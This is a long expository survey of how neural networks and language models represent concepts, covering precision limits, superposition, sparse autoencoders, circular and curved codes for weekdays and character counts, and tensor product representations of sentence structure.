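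Low precision can reduce accuracy. In results from 2022 that Chakrabarti and colleagues cite, the older language model BERT-base scored 84.1% on a set of language tasks at full precision, 79.6% with 8-bit activations, and as low as 33.1% with a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. They think their theorem helps explain such losses, because comparing the meanings of two sentences resembles checking whether two strings are equal. This explanation seems to go well beyond the theorem, which is about exact matches in a single layer, especially since further training at low precision can often recover the lost accuracy.

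Other research they cite points to a simpler cause: a few activations are occasionally very large. If most values lie between −1 and 1 but one reaches 100, an 8-bit scale has to cover the whole range in steps of about 0.79. Nearly all the other values then round to −0.79, 0 or 0.79, so the layer loses most of its detail even though it has 255 levels.

As Dooley and colleagues pointed out, the success of quantization suggests that trained networks do not rely on the last digits of their numbers. That success is much weaker evidence for discrete concepts. A unit with 1,000 inputs, 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations can produce nearly 1.8 million different totals before rounding. If the activations in a layer of 1,000 units have a typical size of 40 on the 8-bit scale, changing one of them by one level rotates the activation vector by less than a twentieth of a degree.

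Vectors can still be more or less similar when each unit has only two levels. Suppose the vector for "robin" agrees with the vector for "bird" in 900 of 1,000 units, and the vector for "penguin" agrees with it in 800. If the levels are −1 and 1, the cosine similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, and flipping one unit changes either by only 0.002.

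## What shapes single concepts take inside trained networks

Noise and limited precision do not determine how a network arranges its concepts, so researchers have to measure activation vectors in trained networks. Most of this work concerns language models. Researchers have found single directions, separate clusters, curves and filled regions. They sometimes find more than one of these shapes for the same concept, because the result depends partly on how they measure it.

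### Concepts as directions

The simplest proposal is the *linear representation hypothesis*. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, divide it into two claims: each concept has its own direction in activation space, and an activation vector is a sum of a few such directions. In symbols,

*x* = *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + …,

where *v*ᵢ is the direction for concept *i* and *f*ᵢ is its strength, which is 0 for most concepts on any given input.

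A direction can represent either a discrete or a continuous concept. Researchers have found directions for the truth of a statement, which requires only two strengths (present and absent), and for the latitude of a place, which requires a range of strengths. The list of directions is discrete in both cases. A vector halfway between the directions for "true" and "latitude" represents some of each, not a third concept between them.

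A layer with 4,096 units has room for at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model probably needs many more concepts than that. It can fit them in if the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call *superposition*. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016. Suppose 50 concepts are present, each with a strength of 1. Measuring one concept along its direction also picks up a little of the others, which adds an error with a standard deviation of √50 × 0.016, or about 0.11. If a concept counts as present when its measured strength exceeds 0.5, an absent concept looks present only about 3 times in a million. With 100,000 concepts in total, that is about one false alarm for every three inputs. If 500 concepts are present at once, the error rises to 0.35, and about 8% of the absent concepts look present.

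Superposition therefore works best for concepts that are rarely active, and better for present-or-absent concepts than for finely graded ones. An error of 0.11 hardly ever turns a 0 into a 1, but it easily hides the difference between 0.60 and 0.65. Training can reduce the error by giving concepts that often occur together less overlap than random directions would have.

To find the directions, researchers train a second network called a *sparse autoencoder*. It converts an activation vector *x* into a long list of strengths, *z* = ReLU(*xW*), most of which are 0. It then multiplies each strength by a stored direction and adds up the results to get an approximation of *x*. The stored directions are the rows of a matrix *D*, and training adjusts *W* and *D* to minimize

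‖*x* − *zD*‖² + λ × (a penalty for using many directions).

Each stored direction is called a *feature*, and people usually interpret it by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Every sparse autoencoder produces a list of separate features with graded strengths, whatever the network's concepts are like, so this format is built into the method.

### Units and regions that act like switches

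Grammar provides some of the best evidence for near-discrete codes. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, reviews this evidence and explains why networks can behave both discretely and continuously. Many networks use functions that flatten out at both ends, such as the logistic function. A unit's output then changes gradually when its total input is near 0, but stays close to one of two values when the input is far from 0.

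In the language model RoBERTa, one neuron responds to verbs in the simple past and another to verbs in the present continuous. When researchers changed the activation of a single neuron in an older translation network, the Spanish translation of "the interested parties" switched from *las partes interesadas* to *los partidos interesados*. The article, noun and adjective all changed from feminine to masculine, and the new phrase is correct Spanish, though it refers to political parties. In BERT, one attention head (one of several attention operations in a layer) links possessives such as "its" to their nouns, even with five tokens in between. Gemma 2B uses the same group of components to make verbs agree with their subjects in English and in Spanish.

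Boleda counts a mechanism as near-symbolic if a small part of the network is causally involved in encoding or processing a single linguistic construct. This criterion concerns location more than discreteness, since a single neuron can hold a smoothly varying quantity and a pattern spread over a thousand neurons can have just two states. The Spanish example doesn't settle whether the code is discrete either, because Spanish has no article between *las* and *los*, so the output would have to switch even if the underlying code were graded. Boleda also reports that about 90% of the attention heads in GPT-2 small have several unrelated functions, and that back-up heads partly take over when researchers disable the usual ones. Boleda therefore concludes that language models process some aspects of grammar almost symbolically and word meanings in a much more distributed way.

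A more direct test of discreteness is to move an activation vector gradually and see how the output changes. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the vectors *A* and *B* that two prompts produce after the first layer. They replaced *A* with *A* + α(*B* − *A*) for 50 values of α between 0 and 1, and measured how far the vector in the last layer moved. One pair of prompts began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended with "very" or "in". As α increased, the output hardly changed at first, jumped near the middle, and then hardly changed again. For a pair that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate in the smallest model.

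Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas stable regions. They compared 1,000 pairs of unrelated book passages in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were steeper in larger models and later in training, and networks with random weights had none. Several other model families gave similar results, but Gemma did not.

A stable region works much like the rounding step in the argument about drift, because later layers shrink a small displacement instead of passing it on. This agrees with Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' finding that pretrained models turn an average of several tokens into something close to one token. But a region is not a symbol, because differences inside it can matter. "Mist" and "dust" seem to share a region, yet the output shifts steadily between them.

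Researchers can also force a network to use discrete representations, as Alex Tamkin, Mohammad Taufeeque and Noah Goodman did in 2023 with *codebook features*. At each layer, their networks compare the activations with a stored list of vectors, choose the few that match best, and pass on only their sum. Each vector is either in the sum or not, with no variation in strength. Language models with up to 410 million parameters performed only modestly worse, and switching on selected vectors changed the topic of their text. In a simpler experiment, a network learned to imitate a finite automaton with far more states than the network had neurons, and individual stored vectors came to represent individual states.

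These results show that discrete codes suffice for much of what such models do. They are weaker evidence about ordinary networks, partly because discrete codes can approximate continuous ones. Choosing 8 vectors from a list of 10,000 allows more than 10²⁷ combinations, enough to match a smooth curve very closely.

### Circles for weekdays and months

Engels and colleagues argue that some concepts cannot be captured by a single direction, because they need two or more dimensions and cannot be split into simpler ones. They define a two-dimensional feature as reducible if some rotation of its axes divides it into two statistically independent parts, as with latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, as with separate directions for separate breeds of dog. A circle is not reducible. Knowing one coordinate of a point on it narrows the other to two values, so the coordinates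 are not independent, and both are usually nonzero, so they occur together.

Engels and colleagues looked for such features by grouping a sparse autoencoder's features that point in similar directions and reconstructing the activation vectors from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the groups for weekdays, months and twentieth-century years each formed a circle in the right order. Out of 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a measure of irreducibility.

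Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers moved the code for one day to the position of another on the circle and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole vector. However, GPT-2 also has the circles and got only 8 weekday and 10 month questions right, so a network can have a circular code without being able to calculate with it.

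*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B does calendar arithmetic with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary sums. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8, gets 14, and converts 14 to February. It does not rotate around a circle of months, where adding four months would be a third of a turn. The codes it uses for the sum repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, which suits decimal arithmetic, and not every 12. This is compatible with the finding that moving a code around the circle changes which day or month the network starts from, because that finding doesn't show that the network adds by rotating.

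Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tried to improve these decimal codes directly. Llama-3.1-8B answered 36.3% of 1,074 month questions correctly, with most errors on large sums. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 71.9%. Training the model only to move its internal codes for the starting month and the number of months towards evenly spaced points on ideal circles raised it to 73.3%, even though this training never scored the model's answers. Copying the improved circles into the original model raised its score only to 37.3%, but copying the 16 directions that had changed the most recovered most of the gain. The visible circles are therefore only part of the mechanism, and training towards ideal circles also improves parts of the mechanism outside them.

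### A curve for counting characters

Networks also track some quantities that, unlike months, have no names. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens without the page layout, so it has to count the characters since the last line break, compare that count with the length of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

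A linear formula recovers the count from the activation vector very well (*R*² = 0.985), but the average vectors for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve rather than a single direction. Six dimensions contain 95% of the variation among them.

Because the counts lie on a curve, a weighted sum of the activations can peak at any chosen count, such as 50. On a straight line, the sum would steadily rise or fall, so it could peak only at one end. Attention heads in the model use the curve to detect the end of a line. They rotate the curve for the line width to align it with the curve for the current count at a certain offset, so the match is strongest when a certain number of characters remain. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of how many remain. Using a separate dimension for each of the 150 counts would also work, but would need far more dimensions.

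To test the curve, Gurnee and colleagues took a line with 42 characters and replaced the code for its character count with the average code for other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line. Erasing the six dimensions made the model's predictions much worse where a line break came next, but hardly affected its other predictions. Todd and colleagues found that a similar code matters in Llama-3.1-8B. Training the model towards an ideal helix reduced its average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 4.6.

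A concept with discrete values can have a representation that is better described as continuous. For example, classifiers trained to read a character count (one of 150 values) from the early layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku are typically wrong by about 5 characters. The representations of neighbouring counts overlap so much that the network seems to store an approximate length rather than a particular integer.

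### Mixtures of prototypes and degrees of belief

A concept can also occupy a filled region instead of a curve. In *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed that the vision model DINOv2 represents part of an image by mixing prototypes. A patch of fur, for example, might combine one mixture of animals, one of colours and one of textures. Within each mixture the weights are positive and add up to 1, as in 70% brown and 30% grey, so the possible mixtures fill a convex region with the prototypes at its corners. These regions resemble those in Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces, except that his prototypes usually lie inside their regions.

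The structure of a transformer gives some support to the proposal. The weights in an attention head are positive and add to 1, so its output is always a mixture of the vectors it attends to. A layer adds the outputs of several heads, so it produces a sum of mixtures. But the separate mixtures can be hard to recover from that sum. If two scales run along the same direction from 0 to 1, a total of 1 could come from 0.5 and 0.5 or from 0.2 and 0.8.

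Uncertainty gives a clearer reason for a filled region. Suppose a process has three hidden states, A, B and C, and an observer sees only the symbols it produces. The observer's probabilities for the three states, called a *belief state*, specify a point in a triangle, or *simplex*, whose corners represent certainty. Suppose one symbol has probability 0.8 in state A and 0.1 in each of the others. An observer who starts with equal probabilities and sees this symbol moves to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), close to corner A. If the hidden state does not change and the next symbol has probability 0.8 in B and 0.1 in each of the others, the belief state becomes (0.47, 0.47, 0.06), near the middle of one side.

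In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the symbols of such a process. A linear map from its activation vectors to the triangle recovered the correct belief states, which form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Although the hidden states are discrete, the network's representation is not, because a good predictor has to track how likely each state is. So even if the world contains separate kinds of things, a network may not represent them with separate states.

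Larger models also encode beliefs in a structured way. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied language models whose predictions followed a normal distribution. They tried to change the distribution's mean from 300 to 500 while keeping its standard deviation at 100. They first moved the activation vector in a straight line towards the average vector for a mean of 700. The mean reached 500, but the distribution became much too wide. When they instead followed the curve through the average vectors for different means, the standard deviation stayed close to 100.

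A short calculation suggests why a straight line is the wrong path. If two beliefs are centred on 300 and 700, each with a standard deviation of 100, an even mixture of them has an average of 500 but a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²), or about 224. The mixture represents someone who can't decide between 300 and 700, not someone who expects roughly 500. In the simplex of all possible beliefs, mixtures of two beliefs lie on the straight line between them, while normal distributions with different averages form a curve. A curved code can therefore lie within a simplex.

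### How the tool shapes the finding

The curve for character counts looks different through a sparse autoencoder. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features for the count, each active over a limited range. One, for example, responds to counts of about 35 to 55, and another to about 45 to 65. For most counts, two features are active, and their strengths show where the count lies between them. The model therefore does more than sort positions into ten overlapping categories, though someone who saw only the features might think that was all it did. Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten features and the curve as two descriptions of the same code.

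The number of features a concept appears to split into can depend entirely on the tool used to find them. Suppose a concept varies smoothly around a circle, and a sparse autoencoder can use only one feature at a time. If the nearest feature points δ degrees away from the true position, the best approximation leaves out a fraction sin²δ of the squared length. With 12 evenly spaced features, δ is at most 15 degrees and this error is at most 6.7%. With 36 features, the error is at most 0.8%. The same continuous concept therefore appears as 12 or 36 separate ones, depending on the size of the dictionary. If two features can be active together, three are enough to reproduce every point on the circle exactly.

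*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a curve. It can *capture* the curve with a small group of features that are active together along its whole length, *shatter* it into stretches covered by different features, or *dilute* it among many overlapping features. In tests on artificial data with 48 known shapes, capture worked best when the autoencoder could use about four features at a time. On real activations from Llama-3.1-8B, all five types of autoencoder tested mostly diluted the curves. For the curve of years, some features responded to the last digit, and so were active for every tenth year, while others responded to the decade.

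These results may explain why Engels and colleagues found so few circles. Their search grouped features that point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues found that this method failed to separate features for colours, weekdays and temperatures, whereas grouping features by how often they were active together worked well. They also applied their own grouping method without labels and found an unexpected curve for how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

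Fitting a smooth curve to activations can make a concept look continuous even when it may not be. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, averaged the activation vectors of Llama-3.1-8B for each of the seven possible answers to weekday questions and drew a smooth closed curve through the averages. A smooth closed curve can be drawn through any seven points, so its smoothness is not evidence about the space between them.

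Wurgaft and colleagues therefore tested the curve by moving activation vectors along it (steering). Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's most probable answer changed to Tuesday and then to Wednesday. Along a straight line, the answer could jump between days that are not neighbours. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, outputs along the curve stayed about 2.8 times closer to the model's normal outputs than those along a straight line. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) also found that curved steering works better, especially for concepts whose activations depart strongly from a flat arrangement. The size of this departure varies considerably between concepts.

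This is good evidence that the order of the days around the curve matters, but weaker evidence that points between the days have their own meanings. Halfway from Tuesday to Wednesday, the model gives substantial probability to both days, but there is no day between them that it could output. Two separate states with a gradual transition at the output would produce the same result.

### What lies between Monday and Tuesday

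To tell a continuous ring from seven clusters, an experimenter has to find inputs that should lie between the days and check whether positions there affect the network as expected. Engels and colleagues took a first step when they found that, in Mistral 7B, phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved the code for Monday slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the ring might represent continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports a much fuller set of tests, and the table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

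| Test | Expected for a continuous ring | Expected for seven states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer around the ring in equal steps at layer 2 | Later layers change steadily | Little change near each day, rapid change between days | Seven steps |
| Steer halfway to the next or previous day, then have the model predict an hour | A later or earlier hour | No change | Less than 0.02 hours |
| Describe uncertainty between two days | Codes between the days | Codes near one day or the other | Mostly near one day, but closer to the centre |
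| Put each weekday at the end of the same web text | The text can rotate the days around the ring | Seven clusters remain | Seven clusters |

The model does represent the time of day outside the plane of the ring. Steering by the same distance in one such direction moved the predicted hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the small shift that Engels and colleagues had seen, but for clock times it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" had a similar effect.

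In the weekday code, the vector for a sentence that gave Monday and Wednesday equal chances stayed close to the line from the centre of the ring to one of the days, and moved 21 to 27% closer to the centre. The distance from the centre therefore seems to reflect how strongly the sentence indicates a day, much like the strength of a direction. If the code mixed beliefs the way Shai and colleagues found in their small transformer, the vector should have been halfway between Monday and Wednesday.

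Averages and scatter can easily mislead, as the web texts show. At first the codes for each day were so spread out that they filled much of the space between the days. Gupta and colleagues gave each text seven endings, one for each weekday, and subtracted the average of the seven codes from each. The typical spread fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, and seven clusters appeared. Most of the original scatter came from the surrounding text, which had shifted all seven days together.

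The result also depends on the steering layer. Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28 of 32, where the vector is already close to the output, and saw smooth changes. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2 with the same prompts, the changes came in steps. The layers in between seem to pull the vector towards one of the days, as in the stable regions that Janiak and colleagues described. Part of the effect arises because weekday names are separate tokens, but a weaker version remained after Gupta and colleagues excluded those tokens from the measurement. They caution that researchers do not fully understand why some regions are less sensitive than others.

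The weekday code is close to discrete in sense (c) from the first section, because the days are isolated and the space between them has no known meaning. It still differs from a set of symbols, because Monday lies closer to Tuesday than to Thursday. The tests concern finished networks, so they do not show whether slightly different training data would give a slightly different concept of Monday.

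Weekdays are a favourable case for discreteness, since there are only seven of them. The closest comparable test of a continuous quantity comes from Wurgaft and colleagues, who trained a network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. They steered its activation vectors along a curve for the car's position and converted the results into pictures. The car moved smoothly up the hill through positions it can really occupy. When they steered along a straight line between the same end points, the car blurred and then jumped to its destination. So in this network, the space between two observed positions has a meaning. For colour, Bhalla and colleagues found that steering from one average to another changed a language model's answers smoothly, but the same kind of evidence was misleading for weekdays. Gupta and colleagues leave their tests on colour to future work.

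## How vectors can hold structured combinations of concepts

Most thoughts combine several concepts in a particular arrangement. Finding the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" inside a network doesn't show how the network records which animal does the chasing. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks fail as a theory of the mind because they don't account for how concepts are arranged. Much of the later work on vectors that encode structure began as a reply to this argument.

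### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, start from the *systematicity* of thought, meaning that the ability to think one thing comes with the ability to think related things. Anyone who can think that cats chase dogs can also think that dogs chase cats. This is easy to explain if thoughts are structures built from symbols, because anyone who has "cats", "chase", "dogs" and the rule for combining them can build both thoughts. But if a network has a separate unit for each whole thought, nothing prevents it from having one unit without the other, so any systematicity it has is accidental.

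Fodor and Pylyshyn did not deny that a network can run a symbolic program. Connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, had themselves pointed out that simple on-off units are enough to build any computing machine. But Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that if the mind's network runs a symbolic program, the symbolic theory is still the theory of the mind, and the network only describes the machinery underneath. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, puts this as a dilemma: connectionism is inadequate if it can't explain systematicity, but if it does so by implementing a language of thought (a system of mental symbols with its own grammar), it is no alternative to that theory.

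Connectionists replied quickly. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990), Chater and Oaksford objected that the argument assumes connectionists avoid structured representations, when many had tried to build them. More models followed, but according to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), it was generally unclear whether they met the challenge.

### Why adding vectors loses the arrangement

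A network that represents a sentence has to connect each word with its position, a task that cognitive scientists call the *binding problem*. The simplest way to combine vectors is to add them, as in the linear representation hypothesis from the previous section. Suppose the vector for "cats" is (2, 1) and the vector for "dogs" is (1, 3). "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same verb, so we can leave it out. The first sentence then gets the code (2, 1) + (1, 3) = (3, 4), and the second gets (1, 3) + (2, 1), which is also (3, 4). For the same reason, adding vectors can't distinguish 4 − 7 from 7 − 4, or "if P, then Q" from "if Q, then P".

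One remedy is to use a separate vector for every pair of a word and a position, such as "cats-as-subject". With 50,000 words and 100 positions, that takes 5 million vectors. The vector for "cats-as-subject" also may be no more similar to the one for "cats-as-object" than to the one for "dogs-as-object", so a network that learned something about cats as subjects would have to learn it again for cats as objects.

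Another remedy is to reserve a group of units for each position. NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce written English, took seven letters at a time as input and had a separate group of units for each position. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, considered such groups unnatural in a network. Networks get much of their power from spreading each item over many units, and he wanted to spread the positions over many units too.

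### Multiplying fillers by roles

Smolensky's solution, which he first presented at a conference in 1987 in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, describes a structure as a set of *roles* (positions) and *fillers* (the items that occupy them). Each role and each filler has its own vector. A *tensor product representation* (TPR) multiplies every number in a filler's vector by every number in its role's vector, and then adds the results for all the pairs:

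code = *f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …

In this example, the vector for "cats" is (2, 1), the vector for the subject role is (1, 0), and the vector for the object role is (0, 1). The product of "cats" and the subject role is then (2×1, 2×0, 1×1, 1×0), or (2, 0, 1, 0).

| Sentence | Subject with its role | Object with its role | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | (2, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 3) | (2, 1, 1, 3) |
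| dogs chase cats | (1, 0, 3, 0) | (0, 2, 0, 1) | (1, 2, 3, 1) |

The two sentences now have different codes, and a calculation called *unbinding* recovers the words. To find the subject of "cats chase dogs", we split its code into the pairs (2, 1) and (1, 3), multiply each pair by the subject role (1, 0), and add up within each pair. This gives 2×1 + 1×0 = 2 and 1×1 + 3×0 = 1, so the subject is (2, 1), or "cats". Multiplying by the object role (0, 1) instead gives (1, 3), or "dogs".

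With these roles, the code places the two words side by side, much as NETtalk's pools do. Other roles mix them. If the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1), the code for "cats chase dogs" is (3, 1, 4, −2). Every number in it depends on both words, so the sentence's structure isn't visible from the numbers alone. Unbinding still recovers each word exactly, but it needs the vectors (½, ½) for the subject and (½, −½) for the object. For the subject, 3×½ + 1×½ = 2 and 4×½ − 2×½ = 1, which gives (2, 1), the vector for "cats".

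Recovery is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Role vectors with two numbers can therefore fully separate only two roles, and adding a role for the verb requires a third number. When there are more roles than numbers in each role vector, the fillers interfere with one another, but the errors grow gradually. A filler can itself be a TPR, so TPRs can encode trees such as [un [lock able]]. Each level of the tree multiplies the length of the code by the length of a role vector.

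A TPR also preserves similarity. Suppose "lions" has the vector (2.1, 1.1), close to the vector for "cats". With the original roles, the code for "lions chase dogs" is only 0.14 away from the code for "cats chase dogs", while the code for "dogs chase cats" is 3.2 away. A TPR can therefore support both abilities in the "lock" example at the start: applying what is known about one word to a similar word, and combining known parts.

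The formula allows both discrete and continuous concepts. If the fillers come from a fixed vocabulary, the codes are isolated points, like the flags in Smolensky's plane. But a role can also hold a blend, such as (1.5, 2), halfway between "cats" and "dogs". In his 2012 paper, Smolensky therefore added a process that makes the result discrete by creating an attractor at the code of each proper structure, so that the network ends up with a definite sentence.

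Several other codes bind by multiplying and combine by adding. Holographic reduced representations, which Tony Plate introduced in 1991, add up certain groups of products so that the result has no more dimensions than the original vectors. Multiply-add-permute codes and binary spatter codes limit the size of the result in other ways. All the major codes of this kind are special cases of a tensor product representation (TPR) followed by a linear transformation.

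Smolensky developed TPRs partly to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, but he did not want networks to run symbolic programs. He thought networks that did so might be faster and tolerate hardware faults better, but would be just as brittle as other symbolic systems. In his view, symbols describe the information in a network well, but the processes that operate on it only approximate symbolic rules. He compared this to particle physics, where a discrete set of particle types exists within continuous spaces of states. The learning methods of 1990 seemed too weak for a network to learn codes like TPRs without a designer, and he added that if one ever did, someone would still have to explain how the learned codes worked.

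### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

In August 2026, Smolensky and three co-authors reported that ordinary networks do learn codes of this kind. The method of McCoy and colleagues is to guess the structure of a network's vectors and then see whether the network can work with vectors built from the guess:

1. Choose a set of roles and fillers for the inputs. For a list of letters, the fillers could be the letters and the roles their positions.
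2. Fit the formula *W*(*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …) + *b* to the network's vectors by adjusting the filler vectors, the role vectors, the matrix *W* and the constant vector *b*.
3. For new inputs, compute the vector from the formula, put it in place of the network's own, and let the rest of the network produce the answer.

The network may use a rotated or stretched version of the code, and the matrix *W* allows for this. *W* also adjusts the length, since a TPR can easily be longer than the vectors it is meant to approximate.

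McCoy and colleagues began with small networks that read a list of one to six letters, compress it into a vector, and write out an answer from that vector. To reverse Q M Z into Z M Q, such a network must store both the letters and their order. The researchers compared five sets of roles.

| Roles | Q | M | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position from the left | first | second | third |
| Position from the right | third from last | second from last | last |
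| Both positions | first, third from last | second, second from last | third, last |
| Neighbouring letters | after nothing, before M | after Q, before Z | after M, before nothing |
| No positions | present | present | present |

For ten copies of a recurrent network that reverses lists, the formula with both positions produced correct answers at least 99.98% of the time. Using only positions from the right worked nearly as well, but using only positions from the left worked badly, which makes sense because the network has to start its answer with the last letter. Further tests added copying and interleaving (taking letters alternately from the start and the end) and covered four network designs, including two kinds of transformer. With both positions, average accuracy was 97.3% for one combination of task and design and above 99% for the other eleven.

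These results would mean little if the formula could imitate anything, but it is quite restrictive. With positions from the left, for example, any TPR must satisfy

code(Q M Z) − code(Q S) + code(V S) = code(V M Z),

and a network is free to break this rule. Extra parameters don't explain the success either. The scheme based on neighbouring letters has 729 roles and did worse in every case than the one with both positions, which has 21. When the task was to sort letters into alphabetical order, so that their original order didn't matter, the formula without positions also worked reasonably well.

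### From lists to language models

A large language model doesn't compress its input into a single vector, so McCoy and colleagues looked for a vector where information about a whole sentence might collect. They chose the one at the full stop, because it is the first token after all the words. They took this vector from seven models, including Llama-3.1-8b, Gemma-3-27b and GPT-OSS-20b, and trained a separate transformer to reconstruct the preceding words from it alone. The transformer correctly reconstructed every sentence of the kind "The spy helped the poet". It usually reproduced more than 85% of word lists exactly, and more than half of a set of sentences with varied grammar.

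They then gave the reader vectors computed from the formula. When the roles were subject, verb and object, the reader reconstructed every simple sentence perfectly. For lists, it did about as well as with the models' own vectors. For the varied sentences, roles based on word order worked better than roles based on grammar, even when they trained the reader to output a syntax tree. The vector at the full stop therefore seems to hold mainly a sequence of words rather than a parsed sentence.

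These tests don't show that the language models themselves use the structure, because the reader was a new network. McCoy and colleagues tested whether GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, uses it on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, turning active sentences into passive ones, changing past tense to present, and turning statements into questions. They replaced the vectors for the tokens that varied between problems, at all 25 layers, and let GPT-OSS write the answer. Its accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points on average, with the largest drop in arithmetic.

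The best roles were specific to each task. In a sentence, a role might be "noun of the subject", and in arithmetic it might be "second digit, negative, in an expression that so far contains a plus sign". The formula worked best when each token's vector contained the current word and all the earlier ones. An earlier word's role also depended on which token's vector contained it. In "The tall poet helped the spy", "tall" could have one role in the vector for "poet", which it describes, and another in the vector for "spy".

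### Editing one part of a structure

Fodor and McLaughlin had objected in 1990 that the parts of a TPR are not really present in it. When someone writes "cats chase dogs", the word "cats" is physically on the page, but a network holds only the sum of the products, so they thought that the separate products could not cause anything. Researchers can test this by changing one product and watching what the network does. If its vectors are TPRs, then

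vector for (Q M Z) − code for "Z third" + code for "U third" ≈ vector for (Q M U),

and the network should act as if it had read Q M U. Such edits worked almost perfectly in the small networks. In GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit, 100 times each, and 90.3% succeeded on average.

| Edit in GPT-OSS | Success |
|---|---|
| Change 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4, so that the answer becomes −34 | 97.8% |
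| Change which function a program calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one list to another in a program | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |

An edit that moves an adjective might change only its place in the word order, not its grammatical position. One test of this used the sentences "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian". In both, the edit moves "popular" from fifth place to eighth, but the grammatical positions differ. If only word order mattered, an edit designed for one sentence should work on the other. Edits succeeded at least 94% of the time on the sentence they were designed for. On the other sentence, they succeeded at most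 7% of the time in twelve of sixteen comparisons, and between 38% and 61% in the remaining four, all of which involved relative clauses. GPT-OSS therefore largely uses grammatical position, but does not always separate it cleanly from word order.

The edits also showed that GPT-OSS represents words fairly locally but spreads the structure that connects them across the sentence. Changing a word usually worked almost as well when the researchers edited only that word's own vector. Changing a word's role worked much less well unless they also edited the vectors of the later tokens.

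### Pairs that the formula had never seen

Even if the formula fits well and edits succeed, the network may still store a separate, unrelated vector for each pair, such as "cats-as-subject". The formula can fit such a network too if the role and filler vectors are long enough, because the matrix *W* can then act as a lookup table with one entry per pair. McCoy and colleagues therefore left out certain pairs when they fitted the formula. For example, the fitting data might include C in other positions but never third. The formula can work out the missing vector from the other pairs if the network combines letters and positions in a regular way, but not if each pair has an arbitrary vector.

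The formula could still do well by elimination. With three missing pairs, it could place all the other items, leaving three items for three positions. There are six ways to arrange them, so a guess is right one time in six. In general, the chance level for *n* missing pairs is 1/*n*!.

McCoy and colleagues first checked the test on two networks whose codes they had designed. When no pairs were missing, a formula fit both codes well. With some pairs missing, the formula succeeded on the network that used a TPR and failed completely on the one with arbitrary vectors. They then tested trained networks, where the formula did clearly better than chance for all seven language models at the full stop, for five of GPT-OSS's six tasks, and for all the small networks except the transformer that interleaved lists.

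Arithmetic was the exception among the six. In the trial used to choose the settings, the formula was right 43% of the time with two missing pairs, below the chance level of 50%. This is surprising because the formula had come within 2.36 points of GPT-OSS's own accuracy on arithmetic, and the edit that changed a number nearly always worked. GPT-OSS may store each combination of a number and a position separately. But the researchers withheld three of the ten digits from each position, so there may have been too few examples left to show a pattern.

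Success also depended heavily on a penalty for using more dimensions than the formula needs. For sentences in three of the language models, accuracy with five missing pairs was 0% without the penalty and 86% to 90% with it. The penalty makes the formula regular, but it does not create the regularity in the network. If the network lacked that regularity, the formula would predict the wrong vectors for the missing pairs, as it did for the network with arbitrary vectors.

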